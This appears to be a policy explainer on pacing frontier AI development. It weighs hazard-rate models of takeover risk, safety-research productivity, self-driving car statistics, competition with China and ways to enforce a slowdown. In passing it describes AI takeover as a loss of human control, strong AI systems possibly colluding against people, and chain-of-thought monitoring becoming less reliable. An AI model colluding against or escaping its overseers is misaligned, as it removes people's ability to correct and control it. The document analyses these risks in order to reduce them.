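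On 7 August, OpenAI further restricted work on Astra because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the following week, while compute for other models rose by 17.2 percent, offsetting about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that total compute fell by only about 2 percent. Some of the work on other models may have served safety, but OpenAI says the increase came from researchers finding other uses for compute they could no longer devote to Astra.

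OpenAI's handling of an earlier promise is also discouraging. The company committed 20 percent of the compute it had secured to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that OpenAI broke this commitment, and they note that it disbanded the team in 2024.

Shifting work to weaker models can still make the frontier safer for a while, because the most dangerous models then improve more slowly. It gives less support to the argument that safety research will catch up, because somebody still has to do that research. OpenAI says that discussions of pace should cover how companies can best use compute freed by new controls. A rule could, for instance, reserve part of that compute for safety work.

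Outsiders would then need a way to check a company's safety work. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's long safety reports are limited because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line that Ball (2026) highlights in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access similar to an employee's.

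Some supporters of a slowdown think Amodei is asking for far too little time. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland expects that to take many years, and does not believe anyone is a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful company practice and moderate caution will be enough. If the critics are right, slowing down for a year or two would still be useful, but developers would have to be ready to continue the slowdown after that.

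The length of a slowdown could instead depend on what researchers find. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) suggested that studying the safety of existing systems could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches recursive self-improvement. Developers would speed up again once tests showed that their safeguards worked. But they would have to trust the tests, which gets harder with each generation as chain-of-thought monitoring declines.

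## How much safety would a given delay buy?

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from AI, so every estimate of how much safety a delay would add rests on a guess. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, makes the guess explicit and works out its consequences. The paper models an AI laboratory that divides its compute among serving customers, research that makes its models more capable, and safety research. At full speed, these uses take 45, 50 and 5 percent of the compute, and total compute doubles every six months. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous.

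The model covers the period from the first AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. The model has a single index of capability and no separate measure of reliability, so slower gains in reliability would matter in it only if they delayed those milestones. They probably would, since an AI has to be very reliable before a company can replace its programmers with it.

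The catastrophe in the model is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan measures the danger by its hazard rate, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the monthly hazards add up to $H$, the probability of catastrophe is

$$P = 1 - e^{-H}.$$

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 11 percent. A total hazard of 1.386 gives a probability of 75 percent, the figure Gan uses for development at full speed.

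### Why going slower can add danger

State hazard is the danger of operating a model of a given capability, and it builds up with every month the model runs. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It depends on how far capability advances, not on how long the advance takes. Safety knowledge, $S$, reduces both:

$$\text{hazard rate} = (\text{state hazard} + \text{step hazard} \times \text{speed}) \times e^{-S}.$$

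Each increase of 0.69 in $S$ halves the hazard rate.

A lab that goes half as fast halves its step hazard per month but needs twice as many months, so its total step hazard stays the same while its total state hazard doubles. Slowing down therefore helps only if somebody uses the time to make the models safer. If the state hazard is 0.02 a month and the steps add up to 0.30 at any speed, the total hazard is 0.66 over 18 months, a 48 percent chance of catastrophe, and 0.90 over 30 months, a 59 percent chance. If safety research halved all of these hazards, the 30-month total would be 0.45, a 36 percent chance.

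In Gan's scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, cutting capability research until the period lasts 30 months raises the risk from 75 to about 80 percent. Under the same assumption, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by about 5 percentage points, because the lab's compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk.

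*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses similar reasoning to argue for faster technological progress in general. If danger depends only on the level of technology, faster progress means less time at each dangerous level. If technology eventually becomes safe, faster progress makes it safe sooner, and if it never does, a catastrophe is certain at any speed.

They also show that the argument for speed can fail when danger grows with technology but safety tools improve over time regardless of how fast technology advances. In one of their examples, the hazard at time $t$ is $A_t/(1+t)^2$, where $A_t$ is the level of technology. If $A_t$ grows as $(1+t)^{0.5}$, the total hazard over all time is 2, and the chance of survival is 14 percent. If it grows as $(1+t)^{1.5}$, the total hazard is infinite, and the chance of survival is zero. Safety research that needs months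 of testing and human thought resembles those tools, so the general argument for speed is a weak objection to pacing AI.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". This is a much stronger argument against permanent stagnation than against slowing one technology. In a passage quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026), they also write that faster growth makes the transition riskier if risk rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. Gan assumes that haste does not make a step more dangerous. If that is wrong, Gan's model understates how much safety a slower pace would add.

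### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

In Gan's model, a regulator promises that the hazard rate will never exceed 0.049 a month, or about 1.6 percent a month for each of three companies. It also promises that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival cannot take the lead. Development would take 18 months at full speed, so it may last at most 30 months.

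Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Halving a number 5.8 times divides it by 57, so the lab needs 5.8 halvings. In the central version of the scenario, a month of research with 5 percent of the compute removes 8.3 percent of every later hazard, and a halving takes about eight months. Putting all the compute into safety gives the research 20 times as large a share but makes it only 2.7 times as fast, because of diminishing returns. A halving then takes 2.9 months, and the shortest possible time to meet the ceiling is

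$$T_{\min} = \frac{\ln 57}{0.236 \times a} \approx \frac{17.2}{a} \text{ months},$$

where 0.236 is the most safety knowledge the lab can gain in a month and $a$ is the productivity of safety research compared with Gan's central estimate. If $a$ is 1, the lab needs at least 17.2 of its 30 months. If $a$ is below 0.57, it needs more than 30, and no rule can keep both promises.

The ceiling allows more risk than it seems to. A lab that ran at 0.049 a month for all 30 months would reach a total of about 1.48, which corresponds to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The strategies that do much better stay well under the ceiling for most of the period.

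### Learning first, then developing

In the strategy Gan studies most closely, the lab first puts all its compute into safety research for a year and does not improve its models. It then follows its original development path exactly 12 months late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so the lab can match its original pace of capability research with one eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving seven eighths for safety research.

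Both promises hold under this strategy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the central estimate. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent. Under the central estimate, it is 2 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed.

Customers get nothing until month 30. They lose all of the first two years' service value but only 13 percent of the five-year total, because the services grow and improve so much that the first two years account for about 7 percent of that total. A lab that could count on the central estimate could reduce the five-year loss to 4.1 percent by spending 7.5 months on safety alone and then resuming development while giving customers 39 percent of the compute. The remaining risk would be 8 percent.

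### Where the numbers come from

Gan took the main inputs from *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Lifland. The group said it was highly uncertain and offered the numbers "for the sake of example". They are 18 months at full speed, three leading companies, and a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, falling to about 40 percent if outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it. The group also estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

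Gan uses the 40 percent figure to set how productive safety research is in the model. He treats the group's system of risk caps as a 12-month pause, with 5 percent of compute going to safety, and calculates how much protection each month must add to bring 75 percent down to 40, which gives the figure of 8.3 percent a month. The model can't confirm that a year's pause would have this effect, because Gan assumed it. The model does show how the effect changes with how a lab uses its compute and when it pauses.

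Other forecasters put the danger lower. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent, and a forecasting group that gave 25 percent for a takeover by 2100. A lower starting risk doesn't change the minimum productivity of 0.57 or the 0.69 that the learn-first strategy needs, because Gan lowers the ceiling in the same proportion. If full-speed development takes 36 months instead of 18, the two thresholds fall to 0.50 and 0.59, but the learn-first strategy gives up 43 percent of five-year services.

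A more fragile assumption is that what researchers learn from early models protects later ones just as well. If half of that knowledge loses its value as capability rises, the learn-first strategy needs research to be about 7 percent more productive than the central estimate. Something similar is already happening at OpenAI, where reading a model's chain of thought is becoming a less reliable way to check the model.

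### If safety research is half as productive

At half the central productivity, meeting the ceiling takes at least 34 months, so the two promises cannot both be kept. If the regulator insists on the ceiling, some milestones arrive 25 to 33 months late, far longer than the year the rival is supposed to need.

Insisting on the ceiling might not reduce the risk, because the lab would spend many more months near the ceiling. The effect depends on whether weaker research also makes full-speed development more dangerous. If the full-speed risk stays at 75 percent, the ceiling raises the risk to 82 percent. If weaker research raises the full-speed risk to 94 percent, the ceiling lowers it to 88 percent.

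If the regulator keeps the 12-month limit instead, the delay still reduces the risk considerably. The table shows the remaining risk under several policies, each starting from 75 percent.

| Policy | Risk at central productivity | At half | At a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow capability research to use a year of delay, with 25 percent of compute for safety | 16 percent | 40 percent | 60 percent |
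| Pause for a year and move research compute to safety | 20 percent | 40 percent | 54 percent |
| Pause for a year and give all compute to customers | 63 percent | 67 percent | 69 percent |
| No delay, but move compute from customers to safety | 46 percent | 60 percent | 68 percent |

At every level of productivity in the table, moving compute to safety work without a pause reduces the risk more than a year's pause in which all the compute serves customers. Combining a delay with a larger safety effort reduces the risk much more than either alone. OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra models in August did little to enlarge the safety effort, because most of the freed compute went to other models.

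### Waiting to find out

A delay can be valuable even if nobody makes AI safer in the meantime, because people may learn whether a system is dangerous before they launch it. Suppose a new AI system has an 80 percent chance of being safe and providing a benefit of 100, and a 20 percent chance of being dangerous and doing harm of 300. Launching it immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. If waiting a year reduces the benefit by a tenth but reveals whether the system is dangerous, people can cancel it if it is, and the expected value rises to 0.8 × 90 = 72.

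*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies this kind of learning when expanding a technology can't be undone. A company learns about its technology by expanding it, which is risky, and by waiting, which postpones the benefits. The company may know more than the regulator, but it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the gain.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the growth path it would choose if it ran the company with only its own information. The cap stops a company that cares too little about a danger from going faster, but still lets a company go slower if it privately knows of one. They prove that no other rule gives a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what the company will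 learn or exactly what it wants. They also show that, among the rules with that guarantee, this is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later.

The proof is a good argument for adjusting the pace to the evidence instead of fixing the length of a pause in advance, for example at six months or two years. But it does not show how many months to wait, and it assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced and enforce the limit.

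### Pausing early or late

In Gan's central scenario, a year's pause does the most good at the start, when the model in use is least dangerous and new knowledge can make every later stage safer. At full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By about month 16 or 17, even a pause that moves research compute to safety adds more danger than it removes, because the model in use is already so dangerous and few later stages remain to benefit.

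The AI Futures Project would prefer a delay late in AI development. It argues that each month is worth more then, because going too quickly is riskier and smarter AI systems could help with alignment and governance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He expects a "safety windfall" once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, because researchers can then test the actual system and use it in their work. Safety would improve very rapidly for weeks or months, quickly for about another year, and then more slowly as researchers used up the easier ideas. He concludes that, under many assumptions, the best course is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it fully.

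By contrast, when Koh and Sanguanmoo add safety work to their model, they assume that harms become harder to fix, or at least no easier, as a technology grows. Nobody has the evidence to settle this, but Gan's calculations suggest that it matters less than it seems to. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period and half of the early knowledge fades, the best time to start a one-year pause is about nine months in. That leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent if the pause starts immediately. In this scenario, pausing too late can be a much more serious mistake than pausing somewhat too early.

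Bostrom favours short pauses partly because his model includes only the interests of people alive today, who will die of something else if they wait too long. Suppose superintelligence would raise their average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400. If the only alternative to launching now were never launching, launching would give them a longer expected life unless the chance that AI kills everyone were above $1 - 40/1400$, or 97 percent.

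The best delay depends on how fast waiting reduces the risk. With the same lifespans and a starting risk of 50 percent, people who wanted to live as long as possible would launch at once if safety work cut the risk by 1 percent a year, because they would gain little by waiting. They would wait about nine years if it cut the risk by 10 percent a year, and about four years if it halved the risk every year, because the risk would soon be low.

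Gan's central estimate implies that the risk starts at 75 percent and falls by about 64 percent a year. With those figures, the same calculation gives a wait of between three and four years. So if Gan's inputs are right, even people who care only about their own lifespans should want a longer delay than the one year Gan allows. Gan sets that limit because of the rival's expected progress, not because safety research stops being worthwhile after a year.

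In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström classes Bostrom's paper as accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The label leaves out Bostrom's support for a late pause, but Bostrom's model does exclude future generations, a very large omission when the catastrophe could be human extinction. Bostrom acknowledges this, and showed in 2003 that counting future people can justify even very long delays. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found that the acceptable risk also depends on who decides. Risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but selfish actors who value their own survival should, in Binder's model, accept even larger ones.

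### A year or two, or many years?

Amodei's hopes for an extra year or two and Lifland's call for many years mostly reflect a disagreement about how productive safety research is and how low the risk has to be. Gan's formula for a pause shows how much those two things matter. For a pause of $d$ months at the start of the period, total hazard is

$$H = 0.00235 \times \frac{1 - e^{-md}}{m} + 1.386 \times e^{-md},$$

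where $m$ is the safety knowledge gained in each month of the pause. The first term is the danger from the existing model while the lab waits, and the second is the danger that remains when development resumes at its old pace. Solving for $d$ gives the length of pause needed to bring a 75 percent risk down to a chosen level.

| Safety research during the pause | Months to reach 40 percent | Months to reach 10 percent | Months to reach 5 percent |
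|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of compute, central productivity | 12 | 33 | 47 |
| All compute, central productivity | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| All compute, half productivity | 9 | 24 | 32 |
| All compute, a quarter of central productivity | 18 | 51 | 81 |

Amodei's year or two is enough to bring the risk down to 5 percent if the lab puts everything into safety and the central estimate of research productivity is right. If research is only a quarter as productive as that estimate, reaching the same target takes almost seven years. When Amodei compares current models to a gold mine, he is in effect claiming that productivity is high. Gan calls that a reason for optimism, but not a number that a regulator could rely on. A 5 percent risk of an irreversible catastrophe is also hardly "very small".

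The measures now under discussion would delay advanced AI by far less than a year. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen this wait substantially. Lifland estimates that such a rule, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it stayed in force throughout the period, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Modelling by Lifland's group suggests that postponing one pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. All of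 these estimated delays are medians from wide ranges.

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown by the United States alone could gain at most about a year before China caught up, but that an international agreement could gain years and potentially decades. A long agreement would be dangerous if it collapsed, because chips that companies were not using for AI research would have piled up, and developers could use them all at once to advance very quickly.

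## What would be lost by slowing down?

A delay that gives people time to make AI safer also postpones any benefits of better systems. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, counts faster economic growth and new cures among the possible benefits of more advanced AI, and warns governments not to slow progress lightly.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, a four-month delay would lead to about two million more deaths. Lifland expects Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day waits to delay the automation of office work by roughly four months. But a catastrophe that killed everyone would mean more than eight billion deaths. On these numbers, the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about one in 4,000. A reduction that small would be easy to achieve if people used the time well. If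 nobody used it for safety work, the delay might not lower the chance at all, and in Gan's model it can even raise it.

Some benefits also depend less than others on having the newest model. A new drug needs years of trials in patients, which a slightly better model would do little to shorten. The Institute for Progress prefers a version of pacing that would begin only if automated AI research crossed a threshold of severe risk. Companies would then move researchers and compute to safety work, wider use of existing models, and specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Customers might benefit quite a lot from that, whereas under Gan's learn-first strategy they would get nothing for 30 months.

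A slowdown might even speed up AI in the long run. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up this view as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A political reason for it, given by the Institute for Progress, is that if AI does serious harm before governments have prepared, voters may demand cruder restrictions, such as the ban on AI data centres that some politicians have already proposed. Such a ban would hold back medical research along with other uses of AI.

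### A year's delay to self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer the best figures, because police already count the crashes of the human drivers they would replace. Second Thoughts' *Human Drivers Will Kill 11 People While You Read This* argues against slowing down, in response to a US senator's call to ban autonomous vehicles. Crashes kill well over a million people a year worldwide. The author lost a friend to a drunk driver and argues that the safer robot drivers available today would have prevented the death.

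Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had about 58. The rate of crashes causing any injury was 0.67 per million miles, 82 percent lower than the human rate of 3.77.

Those are the company's own calculations, but an outside study supports them. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from IIHS, a safety institute that US insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 81 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind a person would normally report to the police. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76 percent in Phoenix but 35 percent in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample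 was small, Waymo's rate was 4 percent higher than human drivers'. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) adds that Waymo's cars did not use freeways during the study period, and that they often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to hurt.

At today's scale, a year's delay would do relatively little harm. Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, and its cars now cover about 50 million miles a quarter. If they stayed off the road for a year and people drove those miles instead, there would be about 40 more serious-injury crashes and 620 more crashes with any injury. An earlier Waymo estimate of one serious-injury crash prevented every eight days gives a similar figure of 46 a year.

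Delaying the whole spread of the technology by a year would cost far more. Crashes kill more than 40,000 people a year in the United States, according to *Pedestrian and Overall Road Traffic Crash Deaths*. Suppose driverless cars would take over another 2 percent of all driving each year for 25 years, until they did half of it, and would prevent 80 percent of the deaths on those miles. If the rollout starts a year late, the driverless share is two percentage points lower than it would have been in each of those 25 years. That costs 640 lives a year, or 16,000 in total. In general, the cost of a year's delay is

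$$\text{lives lost} = D \times f \times r,$$

where $D$ is the number of road deaths a year, $f$ is the share of driving that driverless cars eventually take over, and $r$ is the share of deaths they prevent on those miles.

| Eventual share of driving | Lives lost if driverless cars prevent half of deaths | Lives lost if they prevent 80 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2,000 | 3,200 |
| 50 percent | 10,000 | 16,000 |
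| 100 percent | 20,000 | 32,000 |

These figures are rough, and probably too high for most real delays. They assume that the industry never makes up the lost year, and that driverless cars prevent deaths about as well as they prevent injuries, which Waymo's cars have not driven enough miles to show. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025) warns that studies of the technology tend to overestimate how fast it will spread, and therefore its benefits. The *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard* shows how much such estimates depend on their inputs. It estimates that full deployment in Washington would prevent 44 deaths a year, based on the city's 52 road deaths in 2024. The same method would give 21 using the 2025 total of about 25.

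Waiting for near-perfect automated cars could lead to more deaths. RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compared 500 scenarios and found that introducing the cars sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives over time. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* cites a RAND estimate that cars only 10 percent safer than human drivers at first could avert about 600,000 US deaths over 35 years. With 40,000 deaths a year, a fixed 10 percent improvement could avert at most 140,000 over the same period. Most of the saving must therefore come from improvements made after the cars reach the road, which a policy of slowing reliability gains would give up.

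Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* counters this argument by comparing it to skipping the trial of a new cancer drug because patients will die of cancer while the trial runs. The post finds both arguments compelling. Waymo's cars have by now produced strong results on city streets, so the case for waiting is weak for them and stronger for a new system without a record. A good average can still hide a serious fault. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta, and Austin officials reported more cases after the company had updated the software, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. Unlike one driver's carelessness, a software fault can affect every car in the fleet. Streetsblog SF's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) calls on governments to regulate the cars as strictly as aircraft to save those lives.

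The most direct objection to slowing gains in reliability is that it would allow preventable accidents. A robotaxi saves lives by doing a familiar job with fewer failures. A pause in training larger general-purpose models would leave it on the road and mainly delay benefits that need new capabilities, such as scientific discoveries. An office agent that deletes databases less often than its predecessor also prevents harm by failing less. But a robotaxi has to be safer than drivers who may be drunk or asleep, while an agent that replaces a careful accountant prevents no harm until it makes fewer mistakes than the accountant.

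### Would China take the lead?

President Trump has rejected a slowdown, arguing that it would let China catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*. House Speaker Mike Johnson also said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge, according to Qi (2026) in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*. Amodei shares the fear, and warned in the September essay that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". A joint slowdown would remove much of the problem, but neither government seemed interested when Forlini (2026) looked at the prospects in *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown*.

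How long the United States could slow down alone depends partly on how much China copies. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but it expects China to need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. This is because the group thinks much of China's progress comes from using algorithms that American companies discovered and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy or steal.

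A simple model shows why copying matters so much. Let $L$ be the lead in months and $c$ the share of China's progress that comes from American work. If American companies work at a fraction $u$ of full speed, China's speed is $(1-c) + cu$. Every month, the United States falls $1-u$ months behind its own full-speed schedule, while China closes the gap by $(1-c)(1-u)$ months. The total delay the United States can accept before it loses the lead is

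$$\frac{L}{1-c}.$$

If the United States leads China by six months and half of China's progress comes from American work, the United States could delay by a total of 12 months before China caught up. A complete halt would use up that delay in one year, and working at half speed would use it up in two. If China copied nothing, the total would be only six months.

The risk of theft also makes racing less attractive. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China could have it soon after. The group thinks slowing capability while hurrying to improve security might even give the United States a larger lead when it reaches superhuman AI.

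All this comes from a group that favours pacing, and its estimates could be wrong. In that case, the group says, American companies could speed up again if China were about to take over, but somebody would have to notice in time. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that US intelligence agencies watch Chinese AI laboratories more closely so that they can warn of this.

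The worry about China is mostly about capability. If a country's companies held back only the reliability of their products, they would probably lose customers well before the country lost its research lead. But that lead would eventually shrink too, because agents that can finish long research tasks help companies build the next model.

### Chips and ideas that pile up

Chip factories would keep running during a pause in AI research. If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's model, a company that pauses for a year comes back with four times as much. Suppose research speed grows with the cube root of compute, so eight times the compute doubles it. Progress that would have taken 18 months without the pause then takes about 13 months after it, so a 12-month pause delays that progress by only about seven months. People would also have less time to adjust to each new level of capability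 after the pause.

Ideas can also accumulate during a pause. The AI Futures Project says one way to enforce a pause is to make companies spend all their compute on serving customers. Researchers could still work out how to run models more efficiently, and companies might produce training data to use when the pause ended.

Lifting a limit all at once would cause a jump in AI progress, but a government could avoid most of it by letting companies speed up gradually. A slowdown would cause a smaller jump than a complete halt because progress would never stop. Companies would still own chips that they could switch to research if the rules suddenly disappeared. Fewer of these chips would accumulate in a short domestic slowdown than under a long international agreement.

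Agents often have to learn from real work, as Narayanan told Cotra. If companies stopped deploying agents for a year, they would end the year with more chips but no more of that experience. If they stopped only the training of new models, they could keep finding and fixing failures in the old ones, and reliability might improve throughout the pause.

### Who gains from a speed limit?

*‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's September essay within a day of its publication. When the leading firms in any industry agree to slow down, smaller competitors and customers have reason to be suspicious. Safety rules can protect large companies simply by being expensive. An audit that costs $10 million a year is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20 percent for one that takes in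 $50 million.

A limit on how capable models may become reduces the leaders' advantage, at least at first, because it holds them back while everyone else catches up. The effect on competition therefore depends heavily on whether a rule applies only to companies at the frontier. Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed for *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, extended the complaint that slowing down protects incumbents from companies to countries. They see both the American calls to slow down and the American refusals as attempts to contain China.

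Governments could also abuse the power to slow AI, and the United States has already used a similar power. Parekh reports that in June 2026 the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days, and then restricted OpenAI's. An official with that power could use it to punish a company for its politics.

The AI Futures Project prefers, in principle, a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk, but admits that a hostile government could abuse it more easily than a limit on compute. A compute limit is the same for every company and cheating on it is fairly easy to prove, whereas nobody can prove that an assessor's judgment was biased. By that reasoning, a regulator who decided when each company's agents were reliable enough to work alone would have a lot of room to favour some companies over others. A complete halt would need stronger powers than any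 of these, but the officials enforcing it would make fewer individual judgments.

Racing ahead can also concentrate power. The Institute for Progress worries that a company with automated AI research could keep much better models for itself than it sells to the public, and use them to gain economic power or an advantage in cyber operations and persuasion. But it also doesn't want governments to create a regulator that a few companies could capture. Fist and colleagues, who wrote the institute's recommendations, add that pacing could become "a euphemism for pausing" AI unless someone develops better ways to check how companies and countries use their chips. Without such checks, a government that wanted to stop only the dangerous research might have to stop nearly everything.

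### Is a slowdown needed at all?

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the Princeton reliability tests, think the world outside AI companies already slows the technology down. In a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they called AI a normal technology, in the way electricity and the internet are. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They expect great but gradual changes.

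Waymo's history fits this view. The project started in 2009, opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and still accounts for less than 0.01% of the miles Americans drive. Narayanan expects agents to spread slowly for similar reasons. In 2025 he pointed out that AI tools for writing research reports were more useful than agents for shopping, because a mistake in a report usually does less harm than a mistaken purchase.

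If AI spreads slowly, people have time to build defences, and Narayanan would rather spend money on those than restrict AI. To prevent bioterrorism, for example, governments could screen orders for the materials needed to make a virus and check who is buying them. He also thinks many safety measures make the world more fragile, because if restrictions work until they suddenly fail, the first dangerous model people face may be a very strong one. When weak models spread widely, people learn to defend themselves and can improve their defences as the models improve.

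Cotra replied that strong AI systems might work together against people, in which case nobody could rely on some of them to keep the others in check. She also feared that companies would use AI mainly to build better AI inside their laboratories, where they don't have to wait for cautious hospitals or law firms to adopt it, and that the rest of the world would notice little until late. This argument seems better than Narayanan's for the leading companies, which have adopted coding agents very quickly, but it does little to weaken Narayanan's argument about everyone else.

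The disagreement is partly about evidence, and Narayanan has said what would change his mind. Cotra asked him to imagine a trial in which AI helped random high-school students make smallpox. He said he could then see a case for some version of a pause, if it would actually keep the technology from attackers. He would also change his views substantially if AI systems inside the companies were acting as team leaders and moving large amounts of money. By Anthropic's measurements, Claude now leads a quarter of the company's AI research work but does none of it with full autonomy. That condition has not been met, but it looks closer than it did in 2025.

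Narayanan wanted to know whether better AI helps attackers more than defenders in computer security. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview broke into a simulated network that had no active defenders, so the result doesn't show which side gains more.

Cotra and Narayanan also differed over how much weight to give a danger that nobody can measure. Narayanan argued that policies that restrict people's freedom need much stronger evidence than policies such as funding research, and that governments would lose legitimacy if they imposed heavy restrictions to prevent speculative harms. Both supported making companies disclose more about how they use AI internally, which would restrict freedom far less than a slowdown and would help show whether a slowdown is necessary.

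Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a normal technology is a better objection to slowing capability than to slowing reliability. If businesses hesitate to use agents because the agents make mistakes, a more capable agent that still makes mistakes won't spread much faster. Greater reliability will speed adoption, leaving people less time to prepare than Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

Several people responded to Amodei's September call by saying that AI needs something other than a slower pace. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company sells most of the chips for training AI, advised developers to "run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The three Stanford researchers in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Be Slowed Down?* thought competition made slowing down difficult. Their remedies included independent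 testing, systems designed for safety from the start, and much more research into how AI behaves.

Those are good ideas at any pace. But the Stanford researchers also said that AI's abilities were advancing faster than the science needed to understand them, which is the main reason other people want a slowdown. Independent testing also takes time, so better engineering would slow developers down if they had to wait for the results before training a stronger model.

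## What exactly could be slowed, and how would anyone measure it?

A government can make developers wait for test results only if somebody can check that they are waiting. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project described four rules that inspectors might enforce. It would start with the simplest, a pause on improving frontier models, then move to either minimum shares of compute or a nine-month lag before a model can help with AI research. The group likes the fourth rule, a cap on risk, best but considers it the hardest to run well. Amodei and the Institute for Progress have proposed other rules. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof is unsure whether a slowdown will ever be desirable but wants governments to have caps and taxes on research compute ready.

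| Rule | What it limits | What an inspector has to see |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Any improvement in frontier models, including those a company uses only in-house | That every working chip is serving customers |
| Minimum shares of compute | Compute for capability research, to about 5 percent in the group's example | That at least 70 percent goes to customers and 25 percent to published safety research |
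| Cap or tax on research compute | The compute a company puts into research in a year | Total compute, compute serving customers, and the size of the largest training runs |
| Nine-month lag | Use of recent models in AI research | When each model finished training, and which of its work counts as AI research |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Use of a significantly more capable model to build the next one | The same, and whether the model is significantly more capable |
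| Redirection at a threshold | Automated AI research that poses severe risks | Whether research has crossed the threshold, and where staff and compute go afterwards |
| Cap on assessed risk | The chance of an irreversible catastrophe, for example to 1 percent a month | Models, safeguards, security and the company's plans |

### Counting compute

Rules about compute are the easiest to check, because companies already track how they use their chips. Suppose a company's chips can do 100 units of work a day, and customers use 70 of them. Then at most 30 can be going to research. felipecalerof suggests this subtraction as a rough check on a company's own figures.

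Companies could get round such a rule by passing off research as work for customers. For example, an outside firm could pay to run a developer's model, use it to produce training data and send the data back. The AI Futures Project therefore proposes that companies promise not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. It thinks harsh penalties and protected whistleblowers might be enough to enforce this, but it would prefer to have auditors inside the companies. AI systems could do some of the auditing and have their memories wiped afterwards to protect trade secrets.

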